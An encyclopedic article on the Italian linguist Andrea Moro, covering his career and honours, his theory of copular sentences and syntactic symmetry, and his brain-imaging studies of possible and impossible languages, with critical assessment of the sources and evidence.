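# Andrea Moro: career and work in syntax and neurolinguistics

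## Education, posts and honours

Andrea Moro (born Pavia, 1962) is an Italian linguist. He is full professor of general linguistics at the Scuola Universitaria Superiore IUSS, a school for advanced studies in Pavia, and also teaches at the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa. Linguists know him for his theory of sentences with "to be" as their main verb. Neuroscientists cite the brain-imaging experiments he helped design, in which people learned artificial rules that no human language uses. Critics of artificial intelligence have taken up these experiments because Moro has argued since 2022 that they are evidence against treating large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting neural networks behind ChatGPT and its rivals, as models of human language.

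All of this work is based on the American linguist Noam Chomsky's idea that sentences have a structure that their word order does not show.

### Structure and word order

Generative grammar, the research programme that Chomsky began in the 1950s, describes a speaker's knowledge of language as a system of rules or operations that can produce an unlimited number of sentences. Speakers follow these rules without being able to state them, so linguists have to infer them from which sentences people accept or reject, and from what those sentences can and cannot mean.

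In "the pictures of the man are on the table", the verb is plural because it agrees with "pictures", even though "man" is nearer. The words "of the man" form a phrase inside a larger one, "the pictures of the man". The head of the larger phrase, the word that determines its grammatical properties, is "pictures". The verb agrees with the head, however many words come between them. Linguists call this grouping of phrases within phrases hierarchical structure, as opposed to the order of the words.

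The cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, an old friend of Moro's, uses almost the same example in a birthday tribute, *Andrea Moro at the speed of 60* (2022), to set out a puzzle that he and Chomsky had discussed. A child could base agreement on a linear rule, one stated in terms of word positions, by making the verb agree with the noun next to it. That rule is simple, and word order is all the child hears. The structural rule is harder because the child must first work out the phrases and then find the head, yet children adopt it from infancy. Chomsky explains this by proposing that the mental system that builds sentences has no access to linear order, which comes in only when someone has to speak or sign the result. Richard Kayne, a generative linguist whose work matters a good deal for Moro's own, disagrees and holds that some linear order belongs to the core of syntax.

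Another pair of sentences in the tribute shows that meaning also depends on structure. "The man who repaired the car carefully packed his tools" is ambiguous because the man may have been careful with the car or with the tools. When the adverb moves to the front, as in "Carefully the man who repaired the car packed his tools", only the packing can be careful. "Repaired" is the nearer verb, so a child who linked the adverb to the closest verb would misinterpret the sentence.

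People do make slips, such as "I and everyone is very pleased", which Piattelli-Palmarini quotes from a respected linguist's letter. Generative linguists attribute these to performance, the use of one's knowledge under the limits of memory and attention, and keep the word competence for the knowledge itself. The distinction is reasonable, but it means a stray counterexample in someone's speech will rarely count against the theory.

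Universal grammar is the hypothesis that all human languages share structural principles that come from human biology. In an interview with Franini (2021) for the newspaper *Il Giornale*, Moro described the newborn mind as a "tabula preparata", a prepared slate, rather than a blank or full one. He also compared it to a stem cell, because a newborn can become a speaker of Latin, Chinese or Russian much as a stem cell can become skin or hair. He likened learning a first language to pruning a tree, since the child starts with more than it needs and cuts back until its own language remains. Moro told Franini that neurobiology has verified the pruning. Brains do lose connections in childhood, but this does not show that a particular lost circuit would have been used for Chinese, so the image is better taken as an account of the hypothesis than as evidence for it.

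### From classics to MIT

Moro finished secondary school interested in the brain and mathematics, but found no degree that combined them. As he told Franini, he enrolled in medicine and then realised that he would not get to the brain until the sixth year. His father signed him up for law, where he lost a year. He switched to mathematics because he loved algebra, but the university had suspended its logic course, so he enrolled in classics to learn logic from Aristotle. He chose his field at his first lecture in general linguistics, where the professor announced that he would be teaching the theory of Chomsky, an American who treated grammars as mathematical structures and as an expression of the brain.

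Moro graduated in classics from Pavia, with honours, on 16 July 1987. The curriculum vitae in Academia Europaea's *Andrea Moro* gives his thesis title as *Tempo e predicazione nella sintassi delle frasi copulari* ("Tense and predication in the syntax of copular sentences") and his supervisor as Giorgio Graffi. Copular sentences, in which a form of "to be" links two phrases, as in "Fred is the plumber", were later the subject of his best-known theoretical work.

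Moro first contacted Chomsky in 1988. He told Caffo (2011), in *A colloquio con il sintatticista*, that he sent Chomsky a paper as a student, and that Chomsky replied that it looked interesting and he would like to discuss it. In the later interview with Franini, Moro added that Chomsky suggested he come over, and that he could go because he had won a Fulbright grant. He already had his first degree by then, so "student" presumably means the start of his doctorate, whose official cycle ran from 1988 to 1992. He spent 1988–89 at the Department of Linguistics and Philosophy of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and went back for 1991–92. He now advises his own students to write directly to the people they want to learn from.

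Moro took his first degree at Pavia, where he now holds his chair, and his doctorate at Padua, in a joint programme with Venice. He received the doctorate on 27 September 1993 for a dissertation on nominal predicates and the structure of the sentence, which Guglielmo Cinque supervised. He also received a diploma in syntactic theory and comparative syntax from the University of Geneva on 17 November that year, under the supervision of Luigi Rizzi.

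### San Raffaele and Bologna

Moro's first research post was at San Raffaele, a private hospital and research institute in Milan. Piattelli-Palmarini, who had met him at MIT, was setting up a cognitive science department there in 1994 and wanted him as its first recruit. The institute's president, the priest Luigi Maria Verzé, had to approve the appointment. According to Piattelli-Palmarini, Moro told Verzé at their meeting that he had been studying the verb "to be" for more than ten years. Verzé, who saw himself as a theologian, was delighted that Moro studied "essere" and gave him the job at once. Moro then joined Verzé's discussion circle on religious questions and started asking him why passages in his later writings did not fit with earlier ones.

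This story comes from a man who calls Moro "like a son to me" and who wrote it down almost thirty years later. Moro had finished his thesis on copular sentences only seven years before the meeting, so the number of years in the story either counts from early in his student days or was rounded up.

Sources disagree about who founded the department. Piattelli-Palmarini calls it "newly (by me) created", and his *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as its founder and director from January 1994 to July 1999. The biographical note to the interview by Caffo lists Moro as one of several founders, in 1993. IUSS Pavia's *Andrea Moro appointed Corresponding Member of the Accademia dei Lincei* (2025) credits Moro with founding and directing it.

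The last version is hard to reconcile with the CV Moro signed, IUSS Pavia's *Andrea Moro Curriculum Vitae*. In it, he describes himself as a postdoctoral researcher at San Raffaele from 1994 to 1999 and claims no role in founding the cognitive science department. He does list membership of the founding committees for psychology, in November 1999, and philosophy, in May 2002, at the Vita-Salute San Raffaele University, which grew out of the institute. According to an older IUSS Pavia profile, *Andrea Carlo Moro*, he helped to found the university itself in 1996. Most likely, Piattelli-Palmarini founded and ran the department, Moro was there from the beginning, and Moro's own founding work was for the university. The 2025 announcement may also have confused the department with one of a similar name that Moro later headed in Pavia.

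The two men conceived the brain experiments on artificial languages during the San Raffaele years. Moro was associate professor at the University of Bologna from 1999 to 2001 and had returned to San Raffaele by the time the main results appeared. He was full professor of general linguistics in its faculty of psychology from 2001 to 2010, and from 2005 he also headed the university's graduate programme in cognitive neuroscience.

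He returned to the United States each spring from 2006 to 2009. Academia Europaea lists him at Harvard from February to May 2006 and from March to May 2007, then at MIT from March to May in 2008 and 2009.

### Pavia and Pisa

Moro moved to IUSS in 2010. He founded NEtS there, a research centre for theoretical syntax and the study of the brain, and became its director in 2012. The school has expanded the acronym in several ways; the "E" stands for epistemology. According to IUSS Pavia's *MORO ANDREA CARLO*, he ran the centre for six years. He also took charge of a doctoral programme in cognitive neuroscience and philosophy of mind that IUSS shared with San Raffaele, and in 2016 became head of the department of cognitive, social and behavioural sciences. One of his courses there was called "Descartes' dream: the brain and impossible languages".

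He was also deputy rector for more than a decade, starting in 2012 or 2013. Academia Europaea gives 2013, while the school's announcement of his election to the Lincei lists two terms from 2012 to 2025. In his IUSS Pavia curriculum vitae, Moro gives both years, 2013 at the top and 2012 in the list of posts. The end date is firmer, although the school's Italian profile still lists him as deputy rector.

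Moro became vice-president of the committee of experts on research policy at the Ministry of Education, Universities and Research by a decree of 27 December 2013, under the prime minister Enrico Letta, and served until 2016. In March 2016 the minister, Stefania Giannini, appointed him her adviser on universities.

The rank of Moro's Pisa post is uncertain. IUSS describes him as full professor at both institutions, but Scuola Normale Superiore's *Andrea Carlo Moro* lists him as "Affiliate professor". The Scuola Normale is describing its own post, so its description is presumably more reliable. La Provincia Pavese's *Andrea Moro a BookCity Pavia* still gave the same two affiliations when he presented a book in his home town on 28 November 2026.

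### Honours

Academia Europaea, a pan-European learned society, elected Moro to its linguistics section in 2018. In 2019 Pope Francis appointed him to the Pontifical Academy of Fine Arts and Letters of the Virtuosi al Pantheon.

Moro received two Italian honours in 2025. President Sergio Mattarella made him a Commander of the Order of Merit of the Italian Republic, with the investiture on 30 May, according to IUSS Pavia's *Andrea Moro awarded the title of Commander of the Order of Merit* (2025). MDWiki's *Order of Merit of the Italian Republic* ranks the order as Italy's most senior, but Commander is the third of its five numbered classes, below Knight Grand Cross and Grand Officer. The online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG) lists 48,184 awards of that grade up to June 2020. Some biographical notes therefore wrongly describe the grade as the Republic's highest honour.

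The Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei, Italy's national academy, elected Moro a corresponding member in 2025, in the category of philology and linguistics. He received the emblem at a ceremony in Rome on 14 November. IUSS Pavia calls this the highest academic honour in Italy, though the academy ranks national members above corresponding members. The academy's *Moro, Andrea Carlo* mentions his work on both the symmetry properties of syntax and the neurobiology of impossible languages.

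### General books and novels

Moro has written steadily for general readers. *Parlo dunque sono* ("I speak therefore I am", 2012, new edition 2024) is a short survey of Western thinkers on language; Heos.it's *Parlo dunque sono* (2024) describes it as a personal photograph album running from Plato to Chomsky by way of Dante and Descartes. *La razza e la lingua* ("Race and language", 2019) is more polemical. It argues against the combination of two beliefs: that some languages are better than others, and that people who speak different languages perceive reality differently. Together they imply that some peoples perceive reality better. Moro told Franini that this is how nineteenth-century talk of a noble language fed the myth of an Aryan race. He attacks the first belief, and rejecting it is enough to block the inference, whatever one thinks about language and perception. Latin and Greek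 do not open the mind by themselves, he says. They have 2,500 years of commentary behind them, and a student who applies that analysis to Italian will see Italian more clearly.

His latest book, *Lucretius and the Bat with Blue Eyes*, came out in English in 2025 and in Italian in 2026. Lucretius, a Roman poet of the first century BC, had no experiment to show readers that the world consists of atoms, so he appealed to their knowledge that a few letters make up every word. Moro told La Provincia Pavese that the important point is that only some combinations of atoms are stable, just as only some combinations of words yield a possible language. According to newitalianbooks' *Lucrezio e il pipistrello dagli occhi azzurri* (2026), the book also discusses artificial intelligence and the origin of language. The Italian edition brought him press coverage through the year. La Stampa's *Andrea Moro*,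 an interview on linguistic racism, appeared in August, and laRegione's *Il dono e la dannazione del linguaggio* (2026) announced his invitation to the Sconfinare festival in October.

The novels draw on the same interests. In *Il segreto di Pietramala* (2018), a young linguist from Paris goes to Corsica to describe the language of a mountain village. He finds that its people left suddenly centuries ago, that someone has erased every trace of writing, and that the cemetery has no children's graves. The trail leads him to Manhattan and to a language that threatens to kill again. The programme of the Premi Flaiano, an Italian literary prize, lists the book as one of three fiction finalists for 2018 but does not give the result. The Istituto Italiano di Cultura di Dublino and newitalianbooks both credit Moro with the prize. A second novel, *Cinquantun giorni* ("Fifty-one days", 2024), moves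 the plot of the Iliad to Milan in 1978 and replaces the armies with two rival theatre companies.

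## The verb "to be" and the theory of symmetry in syntax

Grammar textbooks divide a sentence into a noun phrase, the subject, and a verb phrase, the predicate, which describes the subject. "A picture of the wall was the cause of the riot" fits this division, with the picture as the subject. But English speakers can also say "The cause of the riot was a picture of the wall". This sentence still describes the picture, but the description now comes first and the subject is inside the verb phrase. Most verbs don't allow the noun phrases to be swapped this way. "A riot caused a picture" doesn't mean the same thing as "A picture caused a riot".

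Moro had worked on copular sentences since his first thesis, and in *The Raising of Predicates* (1997) he derived both orders from a single structure. He called sentences of the second kind inverse copular sentences. His book for general readers, *A Brief History of the Verb To Be* (2018, first published in Italian in 2010), traces the problem from Aristotle to Bertrand Russell, who thought it a disgrace to the human race that one word has two meanings. According to Russell, "is" gives Socrates a property in "Socrates is wise" but equates him with some man in "Socrates is a man". In Moro's theory the verb has neither meaning. It supplies tense, aspect and agreement, and the rest comes from the two phrases around it.

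### One structure, two word orders

The analysis starts from the small clause, a subject and predicate without a verb, like "John tall" in "I consider John tall". In *A Cartesian dream*, a volume for Moro edited by Greco and Mocci (2024), Gennaro Chierchia credits Tim Stowell with proposing in 1978 that "be" takes a small clause as its complement. In Stowell's analysis, "John is tall" begins as "is" plus "John tall", and "John" moves to the front. Movement here means that speakers pronounce a phrase in one position and understand it partly in another.

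Moro added that the predicate can move instead, if it is a noun phrase:

- Starting structure: was [a picture of the wall] [the cause of the riot]
- Canonical sentence: a picture of the wall was [gap] [the cause of the riot]
- Inverse sentence: the cause of the riot was [a picture of the wall] [gap]

*Copular Structures and Asymmetric Identity* (Delfitto and Fiorin 2024) traces part of this analysis to Giuseppe Longobardi, who argued in the early 1980s that one of the two noun phrases in a copular sentence is always a predicate, even when it comes first. Moro added the claim that both orders derive from one structure by movement. Some linguists accept Longobardi's claim but reject Moro's.

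Speakers use the two orders differently. One can say "The end of the riot was not the photos but the songs", but not "The end of the riot was not the photos but the beginning", because the contrast has to fall on the phrase after the verb. The orders also differ in meaning, as Valentina Bianchi discusses in the same Greco and Mocci volume. "Bill might be Alex's partner" can be true if Alex has no partner, whereas someone who says "Alex's partner might be Bill" takes it for granted that Alex has one. She explains this difference by arguing that "Alex's partner" has moved out of the scope of "might" in the second sentence.

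### Evidence from questions, agreement and pronouns

If the picture is the subject in both orders, it should behave like a subject even after the verb. One test is to form a question about part of the noun phrase that follows the verb. "Of which riot is the picture of the wall the cause?" is clumsy but grammatical, and so is its Italian equivalent. "Of which wall is the cause of the riot the picture?" is ungrammatical. Word order alone cannot explain the difference, because the questioned words come out of the phrase after the verb in both cases. According to Moro, this phrase is a predicate in the canonical sentence but still the subject of the small clause in the inverse one, and that subject position does not license the gap.

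Italian agreement gives more direct evidence. In Italian, the verb can agree with the noun phrase or pronoun that follows it, as in "La causa della rivolta sono le foto del muro" (literally "the cause of the riot are the pictures of the wall") and "Il colpevole sono io" ("the culprit am I"). In English, the verb agrees with the phrase before it, as in "The biggest problem is you". The linguist Marcel den Dikken, in *The Attractions of Agreement* (2019), groups Dutch and German with Italian on this point and credits Moro's syntactic analysis with explaining the Italian facts without creating problems for existing accounts of agreement.

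Moro's mechanism relies on the fact that Italian speakers can leave subject pronouns silent. He proposes a silent pronoun beside the verb, through which the verb agrees with the later noun phrase. As Delfitto and Fiorin point out, Dutch and German have the same agreement without freely allowing silent subjects. The Italian facts are still good evidence about which phrase is the subject, but the mechanism is probably not the general explanation for this agreement.

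The short questions that English speakers add to sentences also show which phrase is the predicate. Speakers say "Ahab is the best man for the job, isn't he?" but "The best man for the job is Ahab, isn't it?" The "it" makes sense if "the best man for the job" describes someone rather than referring to him. Italian has a similar test because the pronoun "lo" replaces predicates of any gender without changing form.

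Another argument concerns what pronouns can refer to. In "John met his cook", "his" can refer to John. In "John is his cook" it cannot, and John has to be cooking for someone else. In generative grammar a pronoun may not refer back to a phrase within its own local domain, which is why "him" in "John admires him" cannot refer to John. A noun phrase that refers to an individual, like "his cook" in the first sentence, forms a domain of its own, and John is outside it. In the second sentence "his cook" is a predicate and does not form its own domain, so the pronoun's domain is the whole sentence, including John. Moro strengthened the argument with a pair of sentences about the morning star. "Its" can refer to the star in "The morning star is one and the same as its source of energy" but not in "The morning star is its source of energy". If "is" could mean "is identical to", both sentences should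 allow that reading.

The puzzle takes a different form in dependency grammar, which links words directly to other words and does not divide the sentence into a subject and a verb phrase. In most versions both noun phrases depend on "be", so inverse sentences are not a problem for the theory and could even be counted in its favour. But the questions and the Italian agreement still distinguish the two noun phrases, so a dependency grammarian also has to say which one is the predicate.

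### Sentences of identity

"Cicero is Tully" appears to contain two names and no predicate. Linguists who recognise a separate class of equative sentences, which state that two things are the same, accept that description. Caroline Heycock and Anthony Kroch extended an equative analysis to sentences like "The cause of the riot was a picture". A defender of Moro's theory can answer that "Tully" here expresses a property, such as bearing that name. This is plausible when someone is explaining who Tully was, but it means that even a proper name can be a predicate.

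Delfitto and Fiorin want to avoid two kinds of ambiguity. Russell treated "be" as ambiguous, while Longobardi and Moro keep "be" uniform but treat noun phrases as ambiguous, since "a man" is a predicate in "Socrates is a man" and refers to someone in "A man entered the room". Delfitto and Fiorin also give counterexamples to Moro's tests. In Italian, "The director of the department is the murderer of the girl" allows a question about part of the phrase after the verb. So does the reversed sentence, "The murderer of the girl is the director of the department", although on Moro's account the question should fail, as it does with the picture of the wall. Similarly, "lo" can replace the last phrase in both "He is Ringo Starr" and "Ringo Starr is him". Reversing a copular sentence therefore sometimes produces a second canonical sentence rather than an inverse one.

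They also found exceptions to the pronoun rule. If Alexia discovers that she owns both flats on her landing, one can say "Alexia is her neighbour" with "her" referring to Alexia. "A people is its history" is also acceptable. In these cases the speaker is identifying something rather than describing it. Moro's argument still holds for ordinary descriptions like "his cook", but the exceptions weaken the claim that copular sentences never involve identity.

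Their alternative is a silent predicate meaning roughly "identified by means of". Sentences with it, of the form "x is y", are true when

∀s ∀P [Ascribe(s, P, y) → Ascribe(s, P, x)]

that is, when every relevant person s who ascribes a property P to y also ascribes it to x. The arrow goes only one way, so this is weaker than x = y. Suppose two guests at a masked ball have swapped dresses, and someone warns you that Roseline will be Katherine and Katherine will be Roseline. If "be" expressed ordinary identity, the second half would be redundant. Delfitto and Fiorin keep much of Moro's theory, including inversion in sentences such as "Ringo Starr sono io" ("Ringo Starr am I"), but in their view the phrase that moves always refers to something.

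Chierchia offers a solution closer to Moro's. He adds a single operation of predication to every small clause. If the second phrase expresses a property, the operation applies it to the subject. If the phrase refers to an individual, the operation first turns it into the property of being identical to that individual. Identity is then a special case of predication, and "be" still has no meaning of its own. He also notes that in the standard example, a picture is an object and a cause is an event, so the two can hardly be identical. He suggests that the picture only takes part in a state of being the cause. Woodard's doctoral thesis, *Predication and identity in copular sentences* (2018), also treats all these sentences as predications in syntax, but attributes their different meanings to how speakers use them.

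### "There is"

Moro proposed that "there" in "There are many copies of the book in the studio" starts as the predicate of a small clause whose subject is "many copies of the book", and then raises to the subject position as "the cause of the riot" does. On this analysis, "there" only looks like a dummy word that fills the position because English requires something in it. He treats Italian "ci" in "C'è una foto" ("There's a photo") in the same way. The analysis helps explain why the verb agrees with a noun phrase that follows it, provided that "there", which has no number of its own, can take its number from the subject of the small clause. In the same book Moro extended the raising of predicates to sentences with "seem" and to unaccusative verbs such as "arrive", whose apparent subjects begin as something like objects.

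Moro supported the comparison by showing that the two constructions are ungrammatical in the same contexts. English speakers reject both "Which picture of the wall do you think the cause of the riot was?" and "Which girls do you think that there are in the room?" They also reject both constructions after "consider", as in "Mary considers the cause of the riot a picture of Stalin" and "The District Attorney considers there insufficient evidence to prosecute".

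Carson Schütze argues in *There does not undergo predicate inversion* that both parallels fail. "Which magazines did you say there were in the waiting room?" is acceptable because the answer can name kinds of magazine rather than particular copies. "Which magazines did you say the cause of the riot was?" is unacceptable even on that reading. Some speakers also accept "There is considered insufficient evidence to prosecute", but not "The cause of the riot is considered a picture of Stalin". The magazine example is the stronger objection because it does not depend on a judgement that varies between speakers. Schütze's examples remove two of the main reasons for treating "there" as a raised predicate, but they do not show that it is a dummy subject. Moro has kept the analysis in his later work.

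### Why phrases move

The 1997 theory describes which phrases can move, but not why either of them has to. The standard theory of the time explained movement by grammatical features on words, which attract phrases to them. In *Dynamic Antisymmetry* (2000), Moro proposed instead that movement follows from the shape of the structure. He started from Richard Kayne's 1994 argument that word order follows from hierarchical structure.

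Kayne's principle orders words using a relation called c-command. When two units combine, each c-commands the other and everything inside the other. If A c-commands B but B does not c-command A, the words in A come before the words in B. In "read the book", the verb combines with the phrase "the book", so "read" c-commands "the" and "book". Neither of those words c-commands "read", so "read" comes first.

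The principle gives no consistent order when two full phrases combine, as in the small clause made up of "this photo" and "the cause of the riot". Each phrase c-commands every word inside the other, so each ought to come first. Moro calls such a structure a point of symmetry. Kayne's theory excludes these structures, but Moro allows the grammar to build them as long as one of the phrases moves before the sentence is pronounced. The gap it leaves is silent and needs no place in the word order. Moving either phrase solves the problem, which is why there are both canonical and inverse sentences. The book applies the same reasoning to clitics, which are small unstressed pronouns, and to questions that split the question word from the rest of its phrase.

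Italian allows a test of this idea because its speakers can leave the position before the verb empty, as in "È arrivata Maria" (literally "is arrived Maria"). If phrases moved only to fill that position, nothing would need to move in a copular sentence either. But speakers reject "È questa foto la causa della rivolta" ("is this photo the cause of the riot") as a neutral statement. Moro and Roberts, in *Unstable structures and Generalized Dynamic Antisymmetry*, take this as evidence that the symmetry itself forces the movement.

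"È Anna la presidente" ("is Anna the president") seems to be an exception, because it is acceptable when the speaker stresses Anna. Bianchi follows an analysis in which a stressed phrase moves a short way up to a focus position, which would also break the symmetry. This answer is reasonable, but the movement doesn't change the word order, so the stress is the only sign of it.

Some restrictions on inversion have nothing to do with symmetry. Italian does not allow an adjective to come first, as it does in "Wise is Socrates", and Moro and Roberts attribute this to a separate requirement that only noun phrases can occupy the position before the verb. "A teacher is Alex" is also bad. Bianchi proposes that "a teacher" has to stay low in the sentence to be interpreted because it does not refer to anyone in particular. She also suggests that symmetry is a problem for meaning as well as for word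 order. "Alex" and "Bill's partner" both refer to people, and two such meanings cannot combine directly. When one phrase moves, the gap it leaves can supply the property of being identical to someone, which makes the sentence interpretable.

Moro's account requires that nothing come between the two phrases of the small clause. Den Dikken, like Moro, derives inverse sentences by moving a predicate past its subject, but he puts a linking element, called a relator, between them. In his analysis, the "as" in "They regard her as the leader" is a pronounced relator. If a relator separates the two phrases, they don't combine directly, so there is no symmetry to break and the movement needs another cause. Moro accepts such an element after verbs like "regard" but not after "be", since nobody says "She is as the leader".

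Den Dikken's theory explains sentences with "consider" better than Moro's does. "Mary considers the cause of the riot a picture of Stalin" is ungrammatical, but adding "to be" before "a picture of Stalin" makes it grammatical. Den Dikken argues that "be" must appear whenever a predicate has moved across its subject. Moro argued that the sentence without "to be" is ungrammatical because a small clause under "consider" has no position for the predicate to move to. But Heycock observed that the passive, "The cause of the riot is considered a picture of Stalin", provides such a position and is still ungrammatical.

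### Labels or word order?

In 2013 Chomsky took up Moro's idea and gave it a different basis. The operation that builds structure, which he calls Merge, takes two units X and Y and forms the set {X, Y}. This set needs a label, such as noun phrase or verb phrase, before the rest of the grammar can use it. To find the label, the grammar searches for the nearest head. When a single word combines with a phrase, that word is the head. When two phrases combine, there are two heads at equal depth, so the search has no unique result. If one phrase moves out, the copy it leaves behind no longer counts, and the remaining phrase supplies the label. Alternatively, the two phrases can provide a label through features they share, such as number.

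The structures that need repair are Moro's points of symmetry, but Chomsky's view of syntax requires that word order no longer play a part. In a paper first presented in 2020, Moro and Roberts adopt labelling as the main cause of the instability. Their own Italian examples show that labelling alone is not enough. In "Gianni è amico di Maria" ("Gianni is a friend of Maria"), the two phrases have to match in number, so shared features could provide a label, but one phrase still has to move. For such cases they return to Kayne's principle, so their account has two causes for one kind of movement.

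Kayne has moved further from Chomsky. In *Antisymmetry and Externalization* (2020) he criticises linguists for assuming that Japanese, which puts objects before verbs, has a different basic order from English. He derives the Japanese order by movement from one in which the verb precedes the object. His main evidence is the gaps in the patterns found across the world's languages, many of which a single built-in order would explain. The order he places in core syntax is only partial, so one phrase can precede another even if the words inside them are unordered.

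Piattelli-Palmarini reports in *Andrea Moro at the speed of 60* that Chomsky objects to Kayne's view because it has to posit extra movements only to preserve a uniform starting order. Piattelli-Palmarini thinks that Moro's work seems to support Kayne, because raising and labelling both take place in core syntax. That does not follow, since a structure can lack a label without having any order. Moro's original theory is hard to fit into either view, because symmetrical small clauses never arise if Kayne is right, and word order comes too late to cause movement if Chomsky is right.

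The paper with Ian Roberts, a linguist at Cambridge, also extends the theory from phrases to single words. Building any sentence has to start with combining two minimal units, which are as symmetrical as two phrases. Moro and Roberts adopt Alec Marantz's proposal that one is a root with no category, such as "hammer", and the other is an element that makes it a noun or a verb. The second element provides the label, but each still c-commands the other, so one has to move before they can be put in order. If the root moves, it comes before the category element, which produces the pattern of languages like Japanese, where the head of a phrase comes last. If the category element moves, the head comes first, as in English. Children then extend the choice from this first step to the rest of the grammar.

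This would reduce the differences in basic word order between languages to one early choice, repeated at each level. But many languages mix the two orders. German puts prepositions before their nouns but verbs after their objects in subordinate clauses, so a German child has to switch from one option to the other partway up the structure. The theory allows switches in both directions, but in actual languages a phrase with its head last rarely, if ever, directly contains one with its head first. Moro and Roberts have to take that restriction from outside the theory.

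## Brain experiments on possible and impossible languages

Many simple grammatical rules are missing from every known language. No known language, for example, makes a sentence negative by putting "not" after the third word, whatever that word is. Comparing languages reveals these gaps but doesn't explain them. They might be accidents of history, since languages descend from one another and linguists have recorded only a fraction of those ever spoken, or the human brain might exclude such rules. Moro turned to brain imaging to decide between these explanations. *High gamma response tracks different syntactic structures in homophonous phrases* (Artoni, d'Orio and colleagues, 2020), which Moro co-wrote, connects the question with Eric Lenneberg's argument in the 1960s that the limits on syntax are biological and not arbitrary conventions.

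In this research, an impossible language is an artificial one whose rules break the principles proposed for all human languages, typically because the rules are linear, meaning they depend on the position of words in the sentence. Languages of the World's *Is There a Language-Area of the Brain?* (2015) illustrates the idea with a fake English in which "not" always follows the third word and questions reverse the whole sentence. "James Bond can fly" becomes "James Bond can not fly", which looks normal, but "The clever spy can fly" becomes "The clever spy not can fly". As a question, "James Bond can fly" becomes "Fly can Bond James?" People can follow such rules if they try, but Moro claims that they do not process them as language.

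### Christopher and Epun

*Andrea Moro at the speed of 60*, Piattelli-Palmarini's tribute, traces the experiments to a lecture by the British linguist Neil Smith. Smith had been studying Christopher, a savant who could not cross a street alone or learn noughts and crosses, but who was fluent in seven languages and knew ten or so others well. Christopher learned Berber quickly. He never learned Epun, an invented language in which verbs moved to make a sentence negative and objects moved to put it in the past tense. (These are not rules about counting words, so Smith's idea of an impossible language was broader than the one Moro went on to test.)

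Christopher was good at languages and bad at almost everything else, so his failure to learn Epun suggested that learning it required general intelligence, but he was only one person. Piattelli-Palmarini says that "Andrea and I had a brilliant idea", which was to teach ordinary people a real language and an impossible one made from the same words. They would be able to learn both, and a brain scanner might show whether they learned them in the same way.

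Moro worked mainly with the neurologist Stefano Cappa and the brain-imaging researcher Daniela Perani. Marco Tettamanti led the experiments with Italian speakers, and Mariacristina Musso led the one with German speakers. Moro has worked with Cappa for at least two decades. An early paper from their collaboration, *Broca's aphasia, Broca's area, and syntax* (2000), argued that doctors should replace labels such as "Broca's aphasia" with detailed descriptions of each patient's language and brain damage. Broca's area, a region of the left inferior frontal gyrus long associated with grammar and speech, was also the main target of the imaging studies.

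### Grammar without meaning

A badly formed sentence is usually harder to understand, so a brain scan may pick up the effort of working out the meaning. In *Syntax and the brain*, Moro, Tettamanti and colleagues (2001) avoided this by writing sentences with invented words and asking people to spot the grammatical errors. They measured brain activity with positron emission tomography (PET), which follows a radioactive tracer. Processing syntax and processing grammatical endings both engaged a deep part of Broca's area and a region of the right frontal lobe. The left caudate nucleus and left insula responded only to syntax.

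The next experiment used the same kind of sentence to compare possible and impossible rules. Tettamanti, Alkadhi and colleagues (2002), in *Neural correlates for the acquisition of natural language syntax*, scanned 14 Italian adults with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Tettamanti and Weniger (2003), in *The acquisition of natural language syntax*, describe the design in more detail. The sentences kept Italian endings, articles and auxiliary verbs, but the roots of the nouns and verbs were invented:

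- Normal Italian order: molte tille bilbavano il daffio ("many tilles bilbed the daffio")
- Possible rule, article right after its noun: molte tille bilbavano daffio il
- Impossible rule, article right after the second word: molte tille il bilbavano daffio

In another pair of rules, the auxiliary verb had to follow either the main verb or the third word of the sentence. Participants read examples that obeyed a rule they had not been told, then pressed a button for each new sentence that also obeyed it. They alternated between these two tasks until they had seen 512 sentences.

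Participants learned the possible and impossible rules about equally well. Learning either kind activated frontal and parietal regions on both sides of the brain, and Tettamanti and Weniger attribute this activity to memory. But Broca's area was more active for the possible rules, and its activity rose more as people learned them. The participants who were best at applying the possible rules also used Broca's area more than the others did. For the impossible rules, the best performers differed from the rest only in the left cerebellum.

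### Real and unreal Italian

In *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct* (2003), Musso, Moro and colleagues returned to real words. They taught German speakers a small vocabulary, some real Italian rules and some invented ones. Italian was new to the participants, who, according to Piattelli-Palmarini, came from the former East Germany and had never visited Italy or heard Italian radio.

The real rules differed from those of German. In "Mangio la pera" ("I eat the pear") the subject is silent, which German does not normally allow. In "Pia dice che Paolo mangia la pera" ("Pia says that Paolo eats the pear") the second verb comes before its object, whereas in German that verb would come last. The unreal rules used the same vocabulary but involved counting words or reversing their order. The negative of "Paolo mangia la pera" was "Paolo mangia la no pera", with "no" after the third word, and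 the question was "Pera la mangia Paolo", the original sentence backwards.

A second experiment did the same with Japanese. Piattelli-Palmarini had heard that the team ran it because a referee had objected that Italian and German were too similar for the result to mean much. The team recruited 12 people for Italian and 11 for Japanese, and analysed data from eight in each group.

| | Real Italian | Unreal Italian | Real Japanese | Unreal Japanese |
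|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 97% | 91.6% | 97% | 94% |
| Correlation of accuracy with signal in Broca's area | 0.66 | −0.50 | 0.47 | −0.32 |

The signal in Broca's area rose as people got better at the real rules and fell as they got better at the unreal ones. The same pattern appeared for Japanese, though more weakly.

Unlike Christopher with Epun, these participants learned the impossible rules nearly as well as the real ones. However, their success with the impossible rules correlated with a different pattern of brain activity. Piattelli-Palmarini concludes that following these rules is a matter of problem-solving and not of language.

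In *Does Broca's play by the rules?*, a commentary in the same journal, Marcus, Vouloumanos and Sag (2003) asked whether universal grammar could reside in Broca's area. Moro presented the experiments to general readers in *The Boundaries of Babel* (2008, second edition 2015) and returned to the subject in *Impossible Languages* (2016).

### How far the inference goes

Piattelli-Palmarini overstates the 2003 result when he calls it indisputable evidence that structure-dependent syntax is biologically rooted and owes nothing to convention or history. Eight people per language is a very small sample. The 2002 study compared the two rule types directly using a fixed-effects analysis, which supports conclusions only about the people scanned. The finding that activity in Broca's area rose faster for possible rules does come from an analysis that generalises, but it used a lenient threshold, with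 no correction for the thousands of places in the brain where a difference might appear by chance.

The difficulty of the unreal rules may contribute to these results but is unlikely to explain them. Musso's participants responded more slowly to the unreal rules, but harder tasks usually produce more activity in the brain's general-purpose regions, and Broca's area was less active for the unreal rules. The 2002 study also found no reliable difference between the rule types in speed or accuracy, although 14 people are too few to prove that the rules were equally hard.

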